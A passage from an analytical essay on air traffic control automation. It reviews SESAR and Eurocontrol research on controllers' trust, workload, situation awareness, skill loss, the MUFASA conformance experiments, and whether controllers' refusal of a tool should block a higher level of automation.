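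This is the best evidence that SATI can distinguish a workable arrangement from an unworkable one, but it is less clear that trust explains the difference in scores. Controllers may have given the rigid set-up low scores because it interfered with their work, even if they believed its advice was accurate. The significance test also assumes that the scores are independent, but the same controllers rated several runs. Amato and colleagues found no clear relationship between trust and workload, teamwork or situation awareness.

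The interviews partly support the view that trust is yes-or-no. Once controllers had begun to mistrust a set-up, they adapted to the system rather than to the situation, whether the traffic was routine or included an emergency such as a radio failure. However, the gradual rise in scores for the flexible set-up fits the idea of graded confidence better.

Trust remains a subject of SESAR research, but it is unclear how much current projects use SATI. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a trial at the French civil aviation university in March 2025 on how controllers interact with and trust explainable AI in remotely operated towers. Bonelli's *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (2026) describes a test in Madrid in the same month of an AI assistant for another SESAR project, CODA. A yellow circle marked the flights that the AI was handling. Four controllers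 took part, the same number that tried SATI in the CORA1 simulation 25 years earlier. CODA's summary of results covers workload, stress, fatigue and situation awareness but includes no trust score.

### A trust score as a threshold

Suppose a provider decided to move a conflict resolution tool from Master Plan level 2 to level 3 once its average trust score reached 80%. Twenty controllers who each gave 80% would meet this threshold, but so would a group in which 16 gave 100% and four gave zero, even though those four would presumably refuse to use the tool. If trust is a yes-or-no matter, the provider would learn more by asking how many would work live traffic with the tool, a question the controllers themselves suggested.

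The score would also come from the wrong level of automation, because controllers' trust at level 2 depends partly on being able to refuse a solution. They might rate the same tool quite differently if it sent clearances without their approval. At level 4 they would have little basis for a rating, because they would see little of what the software did.

Some controllers would also answer less candidly once a decision depended on the result, because those who wanted or feared the tool would have a reason to adjust their scores. The former UK controllers already doubted that many people would answer truthfully about their trust in local colleagues.

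Low trust scores are more useful than high ones, as a warning. Moray pointed out that they can mean either that the tool is not trustworthy or that controllers need more training, and the provider would have to find out which before giving the software more authority. A high score could reflect a good tool or over-trust in a bad one, so it can't justify a higher level of automation without evidence of how the tool performs. The provider could get that evidence by comparing controllers' confidence with the tool's measured error rate separately for level flight, climbs, descents and bad weather. If controllers were confident in the tool in a condition where it was often wrong, the provider would have a reason not to let it act by itself there, even if the overall trust score was excellent.

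## Workload, awareness and skill

Controllers can work less well with a tool even when they have good reasons to trust it, so SHAPE's researchers also studied how automation affects workload, situation awareness, teamwork and skills.

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the controller's capacity, so the same traffic can mean a high workload for one controller and a moderate one for another. Situation awareness, which controllers call "having the picture", is the controller's grasp of the traffic and how it will develop. *A Measure to Assess the Impact of Automation on Teamwork* (Roessingh and Zon, 2004) defines a skill as goal-directed, well-organised behaviour that a person acquires through practice and performs with economy of effort.

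Automation can improve a controller's workload, awareness or skill while harming one of the others. If software sends routine climb clearances by data link, the controller makes fewer radio calls and workload may fall. But radio calls also give the controller information, as when the pilot of IVB995 confirmed that the aircraft could keep climbing fast, so awareness may fall too. After some months, the controller may also become slower at working out a climb by hand. A simulation would show the lower workload within a day but would probably end long before any skill faded.

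Roessingh and Zon write that even the reduction in workload has been "only partly realised", because automation replaces human activities with machine activities but also adds some new human ones. They also list reasons why awareness may decline, including the strain of monitoring, poor interfaces, over-reliance on the automation and lack of trust in it. A controller who distrusts a tool may spend so long checking its output that they fail to watch other aircraft.

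### Seconds saved and seconds added

Suppose, for illustration, that each flight takes 120 seconds of a controller's attention, and that the controller can give 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) of attention in an hour, keeping the rest in reserve. That is enough for 20 flights.

A new tool saves 20 seconds of routine work per flight. If the tool needed no monitoring, each flight would take 100 seconds and the controller could handle 24 flights instead of 20. But monitoring adds 15 seconds, so each flight takes 115 seconds. Twenty flights then take 2,300 seconds, and the remaining 100 seconds aren't quite enough for another flight.

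Even this is optimistic, because some of the work depends on the number of pairs of aircraft. Ten aircraft in a sector form 45 pairs, any of which might conflict, and 12 form 66, so 20% more traffic means 47% more pairs. Most of them won't conflict, but the controller or a conflict detection tool still has to check them.

A tool may also save time on one kind of task and add time to another. If it reduces talking and adds watching, it relieves the controller's voice and ears but puts more load on the eyes, which the controller also needs for scanning traffic.

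The controller could skip the monitoring and gain the full 20 seconds, and would probably report a low workload, but would be unlikely to notice the tool's mistakes. If the provider had raised traffic to 24 flights and the tool failed, the controller would have to do the routine work again, at 120 seconds per flight. That would take 48 minutes of attention in the hour, eight more than the 40 available.

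### The AIM workload questionnaire

*A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change* (Low, 2004) describes SHAPE's workload questionnaire, AIM (Assessment of the Impact on Mental workload). The developers reviewed nine existing methods but built a new one, mainly because most of them did not show which kind of mental work had become harder.

Controllers complete AIM after a simulation run. They rate the mental effort and the difficulty of each item on seven-point scales, guided by a decision tree. There are three versions:

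| Version | What the controller rates | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-Q | 46 specific tasks | Workload by mental function and by mental resource, and the likely effect on spare capacity |
| AIM-Cog | The 4 to 11 tasks that belong to one function | Workload for that function |
| AIM-Hi | Nine functions, each as a whole | A quick overview |

The nine functions are multitasking, directing attention, processing outside information, managing memory, maintaining situation awareness, planning, decision-making, problem solving and team awareness. A score is the average rating of the tasks in a group. For example, the multitasking score for effort is the average of seven effort ratings. Analysts calculate effort and difficulty separately because there was too little evidence that they could be added together. If a controller's score for planning effort rises from 3 to 6, planning took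 more effort, but not necessarily twice as much.

AIM also has a scale for comparing a new system with the one controllers use at work, for simulations that do not include the old system. This scale is suitable only for controllers who know the old system well.

The scores for mental resources are based on Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory. The theory holds that people have several separate mental resources, such as visual, auditory and verbal ones, and that two demanding tasks interfere less when they use different resources. The developers themselves classified the 46 tasks by the resources each one needs and by how strongly its demands compete, because they did not think controllers could reliably observe their own use of these resources. High ratings on the tasks with the most competition are taken as a sign of little spare capacity. The estimate of spare capacity therefore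 depends on the theory and the classification as well as on controllers' reports.

Low tested AIM in a simulation with two traffic levels, two sectors, and either 50% or 95% of aircraft equipped with a data link. In all four comparisons, scores were higher for the sector that controllers considered harder. Roughly 70% of the 36 expected differences between traffic levels were statistically significant, as were nine of the 16 expected differences between the data link conditions.

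These percentages overstate the evidence. The 36 comparisons are not independent, because one rating can count towards both a function score and a resource score. For the data link, Low predicted only that workload would differ, so either an increase or a decrease counted as support for AIM.

When more aircraft had the data link, controllers reported less effort and less difficulty in the West sector. In the harder East sector, they reported more difficulty and, on the full questionnaire, no change in overall effort. With both sectors combined, effort fell significantly. A provider who looked only at the combined effort score would conclude that the data link helped, and would miss the added difficulty reported in the East sector.

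The controllers had never used a data link and thought their two training runs were not enough, so the extra difficulty might have disappeared with practice. Still, the result is a reason to choose the level of automation separately for each sector, as the SESAR team's findings on medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) also suggest.

Controllers needed 25 to 30 minutes to complete AIM-Q at first and 15 to 20 minutes once they knew it, compared with about five minutes for AIM-Hi. That is a long time to spend after every run, and they also had to remember how hard each of 46 tasks had been.

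### Awareness and teamwork

*The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) uses the researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For IVB995, perception is noticing the aircraft's height and climb rate. Comprehension is realising that it is climbing faster than planned. Projection is foreseeing that it will be above DJK0905 before their paths cross.

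In the definition Jeannot and colleagues adopt, a person's mental picture also guides where they look next. A controller who knows that IVB995 is climbing fast will look again at the aircraft above it. This suggests that a tool could harm awareness even when its information is correct. If MTCD supplies the projection, the controller may know that two aircraft will conflict without having followed either, and so have less idea what else to check.

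SHAPE has two measures of awareness, both called SASHA. In the online version, someone who knows the work asks controllers about the traffic during a simulation. The other version is a questionnaire about aspects of awareness that controllers had identified as important.

An online question about a particular aircraft can draw the controller's attention to it, and answering takes time away from managing traffic. The questionnaire avoids both problems but relies on controllers to judge their own awareness, and controllers who never noticed an aircraft will not know they missed it. The online questions are therefore the better test of automation that works silently, provided the expert asks about aircraft the software is handling.

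Jeannot and colleagues reviewed nine existing measures and based the online version of SASHA on one of them. They recommended further work to validate both versions, so in 2003 a good SASHA score was not yet strong evidence of good awareness.

Roessingh and Zon developed a questionnaire, an observation form and a self-rating form for teamwork, based on a model of the skills, knowledge and attitudes that team members need. One such skill is predicting what a colleague will do as the traffic develops, which automation can make harder. For example, a tactical controller may overhear the planning controller agreeing a change with the next centre by telephone, but will hear nothing if software arranges it.

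Roessingh and Zon tested the three instruments in a control tower simulator at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. They defined a team as the controllers responsible for one sector or airport area, excluding pilots and controllers in neighbouring sectors. This definition keeps the measure simple but misses effects outside the team, such as the longer conversations between controllers in different sectors in the simulation by Amato and colleagues.

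SKYbrary lists short and long versions of some SHAPE questionnaires, but none for skill change, ageing or recovery from failure.

### Skill, age and recovery from failure

*Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (Voller and Low, 2004) describes several ways new tools can change the skills controllers need. Controllers may need a new skill, such as finding information in menus. An old skill may become unnecessary, as conflict detection would if a tool did it perfectly. Controllers may need some skills more or less often than before. A skill may also remain necessary but change in nature. For example, controllers still have to maintain awareness but may have to scan a different display to do it.

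The condition "completely successfully" matters because if a tool detects 99 conflicts in 100, controllers still need to be able to detect the other one, with almost no practice. The better an imperfect tool is, the more refresher training they need to keep up a skill they rarely use.

Voller and Low developed a method for predicting such changes before a system is built. An analyst first lists what the automation will do. The method then links these automated functions to the mental processes they affect, such as predicting or evaluating. It links those processes to the controller's functions, such as decision-making, and the controller's functions to the skills they require. Eurocontrol put the links into software called the SHAPE Toolkit, so that an engineer or training specialist could use them without knowing the underlying tables.

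The predictions for a data link proved fairly accurate when Voller and Low compared them with controllers' observations and opinions in a real-time trial. This supports the predictions about new skills, which controllers notice as soon as they use a system. It supports the predictions about lost skills much less, because a short trial does not give controllers time to lose a skill such as detecting conflicts.

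Low's workload study provides another check on the same framework, which predicted that a data link would affect decision-making. Two of the four decision-making scores changed significantly, with difficulty rising in the East sector and effort falling in the West. The framework had identified a function that the data link affected, but not whether controllers would find it easier or harder, which a training department would also need to know.

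SHAPE aimed for tools that would suit controllers of all ages equally. Eurocontrol also ran a Europe-wide questionnaire survey on ageing. Age is difficult to separate from experience, since older controllers have usually spent longer with the old equipment. If they struggle with a new tool, the cause may be habits that younger colleagues never acquired. In that case, the remedy would be longer transition training rather than a different design.

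SKYbrary notes that automation can eliminate some human errors while it works, but when it fails, the controller must diagnose the fault and limit its effects. Recovery therefore takes spare capacity, a current picture of the traffic and practised skills, each of which the automation may have reduced. How software should hand back control is a separate design problem, and a good handback does not restore skills the controller has lost.

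A later SESAR project, AUTOPACE, studied how to train controllers for much more automated work. The researchers defined how air traffic control would likely operate in 2050, in normal and abnormal situations, and built a psychological model of how human thinking and automation interact. They used the model to identify hazards and refine training strategies. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the results suggest that controllers should receive psychological as well as technical training.

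This is plausible, because someone supervising nearly perfect software has to cope with long quiet periods and the fear of a sudden failure. The conclusion, however, comes from applying a model to imagined scenarios for 2050. Psychological training might help controllers cope with these demands, but providers would still have to test whether it helps them recover when a system fails.

### Brain and body measures

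Equipment can record signals from a controller's body continuously, so these signals can show when during a run the controller was overloaded, unlike a questionnaire at the end. However, the signals are difficult to interpret.

Low compared AIM scores with three physiological signals. Pupil diameter had 14 of the 18 expected correlations with AIM, but variation in the time between heartbeats had only six, even though earlier research had found it sensitive to mental workload. Low did not expect the average time between heartbeats to correlate with AIM, because it mainly reflects physical effort, and 15 of the 18 correlations were not significant. This result is weak evidence for AIM, because a small study can easily fail to detect a correlation, and a questionnaire that measured nothing would also produce mostly non-significant correlations.

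The poor match with heartbeat variation could be a fault of AIM, of the signal or of both. Pupil size and heartbeat variation respond to things other than workload. Light, for example, affects the pupils, and speech and movement affect the heart. Pupil diameter showed that workload had changed, but not which task had changed it. To find that out, Low would have had to match the recordings to video of each run.

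STRESS, another SESAR project, tried to turn signals from the nervous system into indices of mental states, including attention and stress. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the researchers recorded controllers' signals continuously during the first simulation and compared the results with how the controllers handled the traffic, their own reports and the opinions of outside experts. The next phase was to use the validated indices in highly automated scenarios and draw up design guidelines from the results.

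Comparing the signal with self-reports, performance and expert opinion was sensible, because a signal that matches all three is less likely to reflect only how controllers felt. Applying such a measure to high automation is riskier. Controllers who are busy giving clearances show attention by acting, so researchers can check an attention index against those actions. Under high automation, a supervisor may do nothing for several minutes, whether watching closely or daydreaming. An attention index would be most useful there, but also hardest to verify.

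A reliable index could help a provider choose a level of automation by showing whether controllers at, for example, Master Plan level 3 stay attentive throughout a shift. It couldn't show whether they were attending to the right aircraft, so the provider would still need questions like SASHA's.

### Whether higher levels make failures worse

Many human factors researchers expect that as the level of automation rises, people perform better and with less effort while the automation works, but lose awareness and perform worse when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

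Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the pattern holds in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and most took place in laboratories with tasks that people could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The table shows how results changed as the level of automation rose:

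| Participants | Routine performance on the main task | Performance after taking over manually | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff outside their own field | Worse | Not reported | Not reported | No clear change |
| Military staff on a futuristic task | No clear change | Not reported | Not reported | No clear change |
| En-route controllers | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
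| Airline pilots | Better | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nuclear plant operators | No clear change | Not reported | No clear change | Better |

Only one of the five studies found the predicted benefit to routine performance, and none found the predicted loss of awareness. The nuclear operators' awareness improved considerably as more of their procedures became automated.

But these studies are a poor test of the more worrying half of the trade-off, because only the one with en-route controllers has a result for performance after a return to manual work. "No clear change" could also be a real effect that went undetected. The ranking method, which Jamieson and Skraaning took from the meta-analysis and themselves doubt, counts any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, and experiments with professionals are often small, which makes ties more likely. So the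 evidence gives good reason to doubt that a higher level of automation reliably improves routine work in complex settings, but very little reason to think that failures there are harmless.

Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to a paper by David Kaber, who has developed automation levels of his own. Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results and should resemble real work more closely. He wants more finely defined levels and more data, and argues that levels are useful enough for designers to keep until they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful. They also doubt that researchers will ever collect enough data, because specialists have been asking for it since the 1950s.

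Some practitioners have given up on levels of automation. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of cockpit automation levels. With experience, the airlines concluded that the features of an autoflight system do not fit on a single scale, because pilots select them independently and in different combinations. They then let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At an oil drilling workshop, a speaker asked whether anyone found automation levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is much better evidence because they had used the levels. It counts more against a single scale than against rating each function separately, as the SESAR matrix does.

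Suppose a provider is choosing between Master Plan levels 2 and 3 for a conflict resolution tool. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, good results in normal traffic are little evidence of safety at level 3, and may even accompany worse recovery from failure. The provider should therefore stay at level 2 unless controllers can still cope when the tool fails at level 3. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the level predicts very little, and the provider has to test the particular tool with its own controllers in realistic traffic. On Kaber's view, the provider could use the levels to decide what to compare, but could not assume the result.

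All three positions therefore lead to much the same experiment. The same controllers would work the same traffic at both levels, and at each level the tool would fail without warning at a busy moment. The provider would compare how long controllers took to notice the failure and whether they kept the aircraft apart. It would repeat the test after several months of use, when any loss of skill would have had time to develop.

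## Acceptance of a machine's solution

A tool could do well in such an experiment and still fail in service because controllers reject its solutions. In the doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) blames problems of acceptance for the failure of several attempts to introduce advanced conflict resolution tools.

"Acceptance" can mean several things, any of which can occur without the others. A controller who clicks "accept" on a proposed turn has accepted one piece of advice. Using a tool regularly is a habit, and approving its introduction is a judgement about how the work should be organised. Trusting the tool, in SHAPE's sense, is a willingness to act on its output.

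A controller may trust a tool but never use it, because it reliably points out only conflicts the controller has already seen. In *Automate to illuminate*, Trampitsch-Vink, who manages human performance at the Austrian air navigation service provider Austro Control, writes that automation is "decoration" unless it gives people time and clarity.

Controllers also use tools they do not fully trust. For *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, Svensson and Peukert (2022) surveyed 113 Swedish controllers and held workshops with 35. The controllers said that MTCD and STCA saved them time and improved safety. But many did not always trust the conflict detection tools. One remarked, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work", and controllers often double-checked the system's information.

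*Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst) describes ERASMUS, a European project whose software looked more than 15 minutes ahead and prevented conflicts by changing aircraft speeds too slightly for controllers to notice. It reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80%. The controllers did not mind being unaware of the changes, and half questioned whether they needed access to the software's logic. They accepted the system as a whole without being asked to accept each speed change, which is also the only kind of acceptance possible at Master Plan level 4.

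### Strategic conformance

Suppose a northbound and an eastbound aircraft are converging. One controller would turn the northbound aircraft to pass behind the other, and a colleague would slow the eastbound one. Software that looks for the shortest detour might turn the eastbound aircraft a few degrees left. All three solutions keep the aircraft apart, but a controller may find the software's choice strange and reject it.

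"Strategic conformance" is Westin's term for the match between how a machine solves a problem and how the individual controller does. The match can be in the solution itself or in the reasoning behind it. A close match does not mean the solution is good, since software can also match a controller's bad habits.

Eurocontrol's CORA project had tried to build a conflict resolution aid from controllers' own rules of thumb, but its developers could not guarantee that the aid would choose the same solution as a given controller. MUFASA, a SESAR project that began in 2011, avoided this difficulty by using no algorithm. The researchers recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them to the same controllers as a machine's advice.

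### The MUFASA experiment

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a tower. Westin calls them experienced, though they averaged two and a half years in the job.

In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each with one planted conflict between two aircraft. Four different scenarios each came up four times, rotated and with new names for the entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise them. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice.

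In the fourth week, the controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's, which also worked but differed in the aircraft moved, the type of instruction or the direction of the turn. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

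The advice appeared on the screen with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The researchers used lighter scenarios with 3 to 8 aircraft and heavier ones with 8 to 14. They also compared "management by consent", in which unanswered advice lapsed, with "management by exception", in which it took effect.

| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
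| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavier traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Lighter traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Both differences in acceptance were statistically significant. Overall, the controllers accepted 337 of 512 pieces of advice. The 512 pieces amount to 32 per controller, although Westin describes only 16 runs each. Perhaps each controller worked the scenarios once under each rule for unanswered advice.

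Controllers also accepted much more advice when traffic was heavy. Westin suspects that time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully, but busy controllers may simply have found the advice more useful. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it included no bad advice for careful controllers to catch. A provider that judged a tool by its acceptance rate could therefore be most satisfied with it during busy periods, when controllers may be checking its advice less carefully.

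The simulation was also much simpler than real work. All the aircraft had to stay at one level, there was no wind, and traffic moved at four times normal speed. If controllers could have separated aircraft by height, they might have rejected more of the advice, regardless of who had devised it.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of 256 solutions of their own (25%). TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61 (23.8%), but the discrepancy doesn't affect the puzzle of why controllers rejected their own solutions.

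One possible explanation is bias against machines. The 75% acceptance rate rules out a blanket refusal of a machine's advice, but a milder bias could have lowered acceptance of both kinds of solution. The experiment could not detect such a bias because nobody received the same advice from a human.

Another explanation is that controllers are inconsistent, and no longer favoured what they had done three weeks earlier. Inconsistency alone can explain the result only if controllers change their minds fairly often. If they always accept the solution they currently favour and reject every other, their preferences must have changed in 25% of cases. But they accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, evidently including many they would not have chosen. If they instead rejected their own abandoned solutions only as often as they rejected their colleagues' (43.4%), their preferences must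 have changed in about 58% of cases.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, reports a follow-up study in which 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each resolved the same right-angled conflict four times. Seven consistently sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four consistently sent it in front, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. The controllers tended to keep to a general approach and vary the details.

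This makes inconsistency a plausible explanation for much of the 25%, because MUFASA had matched solutions on details such as which aircraft to move and which way to turn it. A controller who always routes one aircraft behind the other might turn one of them in the first week and prefer to turn the other in the fourth. The replay would then count as the controller's own solution even though the controller now preferred a different one. The follow-up does not prove this, since it involved different controllers and a different conflict.

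The controllers' stated preferences also differed from their habits. Seven of them had consistently resolved the conflict so that aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to resolve it, none chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. To personalise a tool, a developer would have to watch controllers work, because they might reject a tool based on what they say they prefer.

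### Human advice, machine advice and clearer displays

Westin and colleagues looked for bias directly by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so it was hard to tell from their decisions whether they preferred either source. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. One followed all the advice because they saw no reason to distrust it.

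The controllers did rate the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more efficient, and closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions were the same in both conditions. This suggests a mild prejudice against machines that may have little effect on what controllers do. The evidence is weak, because there were only five participants and technical faults lost some of one controller's data.

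The nine trainees used two versions of a display, to test whether a clearer one would make them accept more advice. One version showed only the headings that were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed all the safe combinations of heading and speed at once, which made it easier to see which aircraft was in the way. The trainees found the second version more cluttered but much easier to understand, yet they accepted no more advice with it.

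This was a weak test of transparency. The clearer display made the traffic easier to understand but did not show why the software had chosen one safe solution over another, which a controller would want to know before accepting it. Westin also found that the trainees used speed changes more often with the clearer display. The advice was based on solutions they had devised with the other display, so it may no longer have matched their style. The way a controller solves conflicts therefore depends partly on the equipment, and personalised advice might become outdated whenever the provider changed the display.

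Westin and colleagues say that they replicated the benefit of conformance, because the trainees accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of the other 18 (66.7%). But each trainee received only four pieces of advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that conformance increases acceptance of individual advice still comes mainly from the 16 controllers at Shannon.

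### Drawbacks of personalised advice

Even if conformance works, it could interfere with teamwork. A controller who takes over an aircraft has to understand what the previous controller intended, and controllers are deliberately trained to work in more similar ways. Software that adapted to each controller would preserve their differences in style. Two controllers sharing a sector might also need different solutions to the same conflict, and the tool would have to choose whose style to follow.

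More seriously, conformance can raise acceptance without improving the advice. Westin sees this as an ethical issue, because controllers can trust a personalised system more than its reliability justifies. Even so, Westin and colleagues suggest introducing a new tool with advice that closely matches the controller's style, then gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. But that trust would be based on experience with a different kind of advice. A controller used to agreeing with the tool might be slow to notice an error in the newer solutions.

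Westin expects matching solutions to be most useful where no objective standard identifies the best solution, which is often the case in air traffic control. Where such a standard exists, the software could apply the controller's criteria more accurately than the controller does. Its solutions would then sometimes surprise the controller, who could still recognise the reasoning behind them.

### The tipping point

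The MUFASA researchers measured what controllers did with individual solutions. Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, examined whether controllers would accept automation in their work at all, and looked for the point between no automation and full automation at which they begin to resist. Bekier, Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson called this the tipping point. In their survey, controllers were less willing to accept automation when it took decision-making away from them. According to Svensson and Peukert's summary, few respondents approved of such a tool, but they could agree to tools that organised the material for a decision.

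On the Master Plan scale, this threshold would fall between level 2, where the controller approves each solution, and level 3, where the software selects and acts. Survey respondents had not used the automation they were asked about, so their answers are evidence about whether they approve of a tool's introduction, but provide little evidence about how they would treat its advice.

Trust and job satisfaction explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept higher levels of automation. Raising their trust in a tool might therefore do little to make them want it to be more automated.

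Bekier later tested people who were not controllers and found the tipping point in the same place. They had no controller's job or licence to lose, so self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may generally dislike giving up decisions they feel responsible for. Or the descriptions of the levels may have made the loss of the decision so obvious that most readers would have objected at the same level.

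MUFASA's two rules for unanswered advice fall on either side of this threshold. Under management by consent, the software acted only with the controller's approval, while under management by exception it also acted if the controller did not answer. The researchers found no difference in acceptance between the two rules. This does not refute the tipping point, because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so they made nearly every decision themselves under both rules. A fair test would need traffic so demanding that controllers sometimes had to let the software act without their answer.

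### The ADAHR games

Experts in ADAHR, another SESAR project, seemed to welcome much higher levels of automation. Koolloos and Zon's *The Effect of a Highly Automated Environment on Human Behaviour* sets out the plans for the project, which used role-playing games to explore the automation expected around 2020, 2035 and 2050. The project team expected software to give most instructions to aircraft by about 2035. By 2050, controllers would mainly monitor and coordinate traffic, and might work from home.

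The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ADAHR-Final Project Report* describes planning games in which five experts took roles such as network manager, airport agent and airline agent. At the 2020 level, the system offered each player solutions to that player's own problems. At the 2035 level, it offered several solutions for the whole group, each with different costs for different players. At the 2050 level, it offered a single best solution for everyone, which the players could only approve or reject.

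In the game about managing airspace, the experts accepted the 2035 and 2050 levels more readily than the 2020 level. In the airport game, the experts liked the 2035 level best, and their acceptance fell at the highest level, where their only choice was "go" or "no-go". The experts' trust in the system stayed much the same at all levels, even where the airport experts' acceptance fell. Sixty students with no knowledge of air traffic management also played the airport game, and their acceptance fell significantly as the level of automation rose.

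The ADAHR results conflict with the tipping point less than they appear to, because a human still had to approve the solution even at the 2050 level. That level is closest to C3 in the SESAR matrix, where the human can only choose among the system's options or ask for new ones. The airport players became less willing to accept the solution when they could no longer help to shape it, even though they still made the decision. For some people, resistance may therefore begin earlier than Bekier's threshold.

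The experts also said they trusted the system because they were planning flights, so somebody could still correct a mistake before aircraft came close to each other. A tactical controller would not have this reason. As the Joint Undertaking acknowledges, five people, one of whom played in both games, cannot show what controllers in general think.

The airport game also revealed a conflict of interest, because higher automation in the student sessions improved the group's performance but worsened that of individual players. An airline agent who rejects the best solution for the group may fully understand it but not want their airline to lose out. The experts asked to see who would gain and lose from each solution, which would help them judge whether it was fair but would not necessarily make them accept it.

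### Delegating smaller tasks

Recent projects have not reached the point where controllers would have to accept a machine's decisions in live traffic. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in use automates controllers' decision-making, despite more than five decades of research. Researchers often simplify the problem to suit their technology, so the software does a different task from the controller. A solution that is excellent when every aircraft flies level, for example, may be useless to a controller who also has to fit in climbing aircraft. Controllers therefore have good reason to be cautious about impressive results, including results about acceptance.

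CODA, the SESAR project with the AI assistant, avoids the hardest cases by delegating only non-critical support tasks. Marsman and colleagues at French and Dutch research institutes write that the software changes which tasks it takes on according to conditions such as traffic demand. "Authority contracts" govern the delegation, and controllers can inspect it on the screen as an action takes place. A controller who objects can therefore see what the software has taken over, which was not possible with the hidden speed changes in ERASMUS. However, accepting this arrangement does not amount to accepting a machine that resolves conflicts.

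The Swedish controllers also distinguished between tasks. Several wanted software to issue the routine clearance that every aircraft needs on entering a sector, a task they considered a waste of their time.

### Whether refusal should block a higher level

Controllers at a centre might use a conflict resolution tool at Master Plan level 2 but refuse to work with it at level 3. One argument against the provider moving to level 3 in that case is that controllers know the work better than anyone else, so their refusal is evidence that the tool is defective, and a provider should not give more authority to a defective tool.

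Controllers know the work, but their knowledge of it differs. In MUFASA, they rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions and a quarter of their own, although all of these solutions would have kept the aircraft apart. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the tool. A pattern of rejections is much stronger evidence, for example if most controllers reject the tool's solutions whenever aircraft are descending. The provider could show the rejected solutions to other controllers without saying where they came from. If those controllers also found them unsafe, the tool would need repair.

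Controllers may refuse a whole tool that calculates correctly because it takes too many clicks to use. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, interviewed 20 controllers at one central European provider. Of the features they disliked in their existing tools, 45% concerned ease of use, 35% suitability for purpose, and 19% output quality. Poor usability is still a defect, since a controller struggling with a menu is not watching the traffic, but the provider can correct it without changing the algorithm.

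If the cause is unfamiliarity, refusal should fade as controllers gain experience. Westin and colleagues point out that controllers may not trust a tool until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. A trial would help to break this circle and would also test whether unfamiliarity is the cause. In the simulation by Amato and colleagues, trust rose over successive runs with the flexible tool and fell with the rigid one. If objections to the level 3 tool grew with practice, the provider could hardly attribute them to unfamiliarity.

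The controllers in Svensson and Peukert's survey expected future automation to lower safety, worsen situation awareness and increase workload. These predictions could be wrong, but unfamiliarity with automation in general does not explain much of the scepticism. The controllers had been working for almost 21 years on average, had seen earlier tools introduced, and knew from daily use how often tools raise false alerts.

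If controllers refuse a machine's solution out of concern for their role, that may seem a reason to give their refusal less weight. Bekier and colleagues interviewed 20 controllers, who most often named radar work, including detecting and resolving conflicts, as the motivating part of their job and having no traffic as the worst part. A tool that resolves conflicts would take away work they enjoy and leave them with more of what they dislike. All 20 also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than people can, but the researchers acknowledge that the question was leading, and the answer may partly express professional pride.

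The same concern also involves safety. The Swedish controllers feared becoming the backup for a machine, with more aircraft to look after and a poorer grasp of the traffic when it failed. Controllers would also dislike such a job, but that doesn't make their prediction less plausible. The provider has to test the prediction separately, by seeing how well controllers cope when the tool fails.

Liability is a separate issue, because a controller can reasonably refuse a faultless tool if nobody has settled who is responsible for its decisions. IFATCA defends this kind of refusal. Koolloos and Zon expected controllers to become increasingly responsible for efficiency while automation was responsible for safety, which leaves the question as unsettled as the Master Plan's shared responsibility does. To remove this objection, the provider and the authorities would have to put in writing who is responsible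 for a solution that the controller did not choose. Training or a better algorithm would not remove it.

When controllers refuse a tool, something is wrong with the tool, the training, the job or the rules, so refusal alone does not show that the tool is defective. The provider has to find the cause. Until it does, the refusal is a good reason to stay at level 2, because controllers who reject a level 3 tool would spend their time overriding it. The refusal should not rule out level 3 permanently, since the provider may be able to remove the cause.

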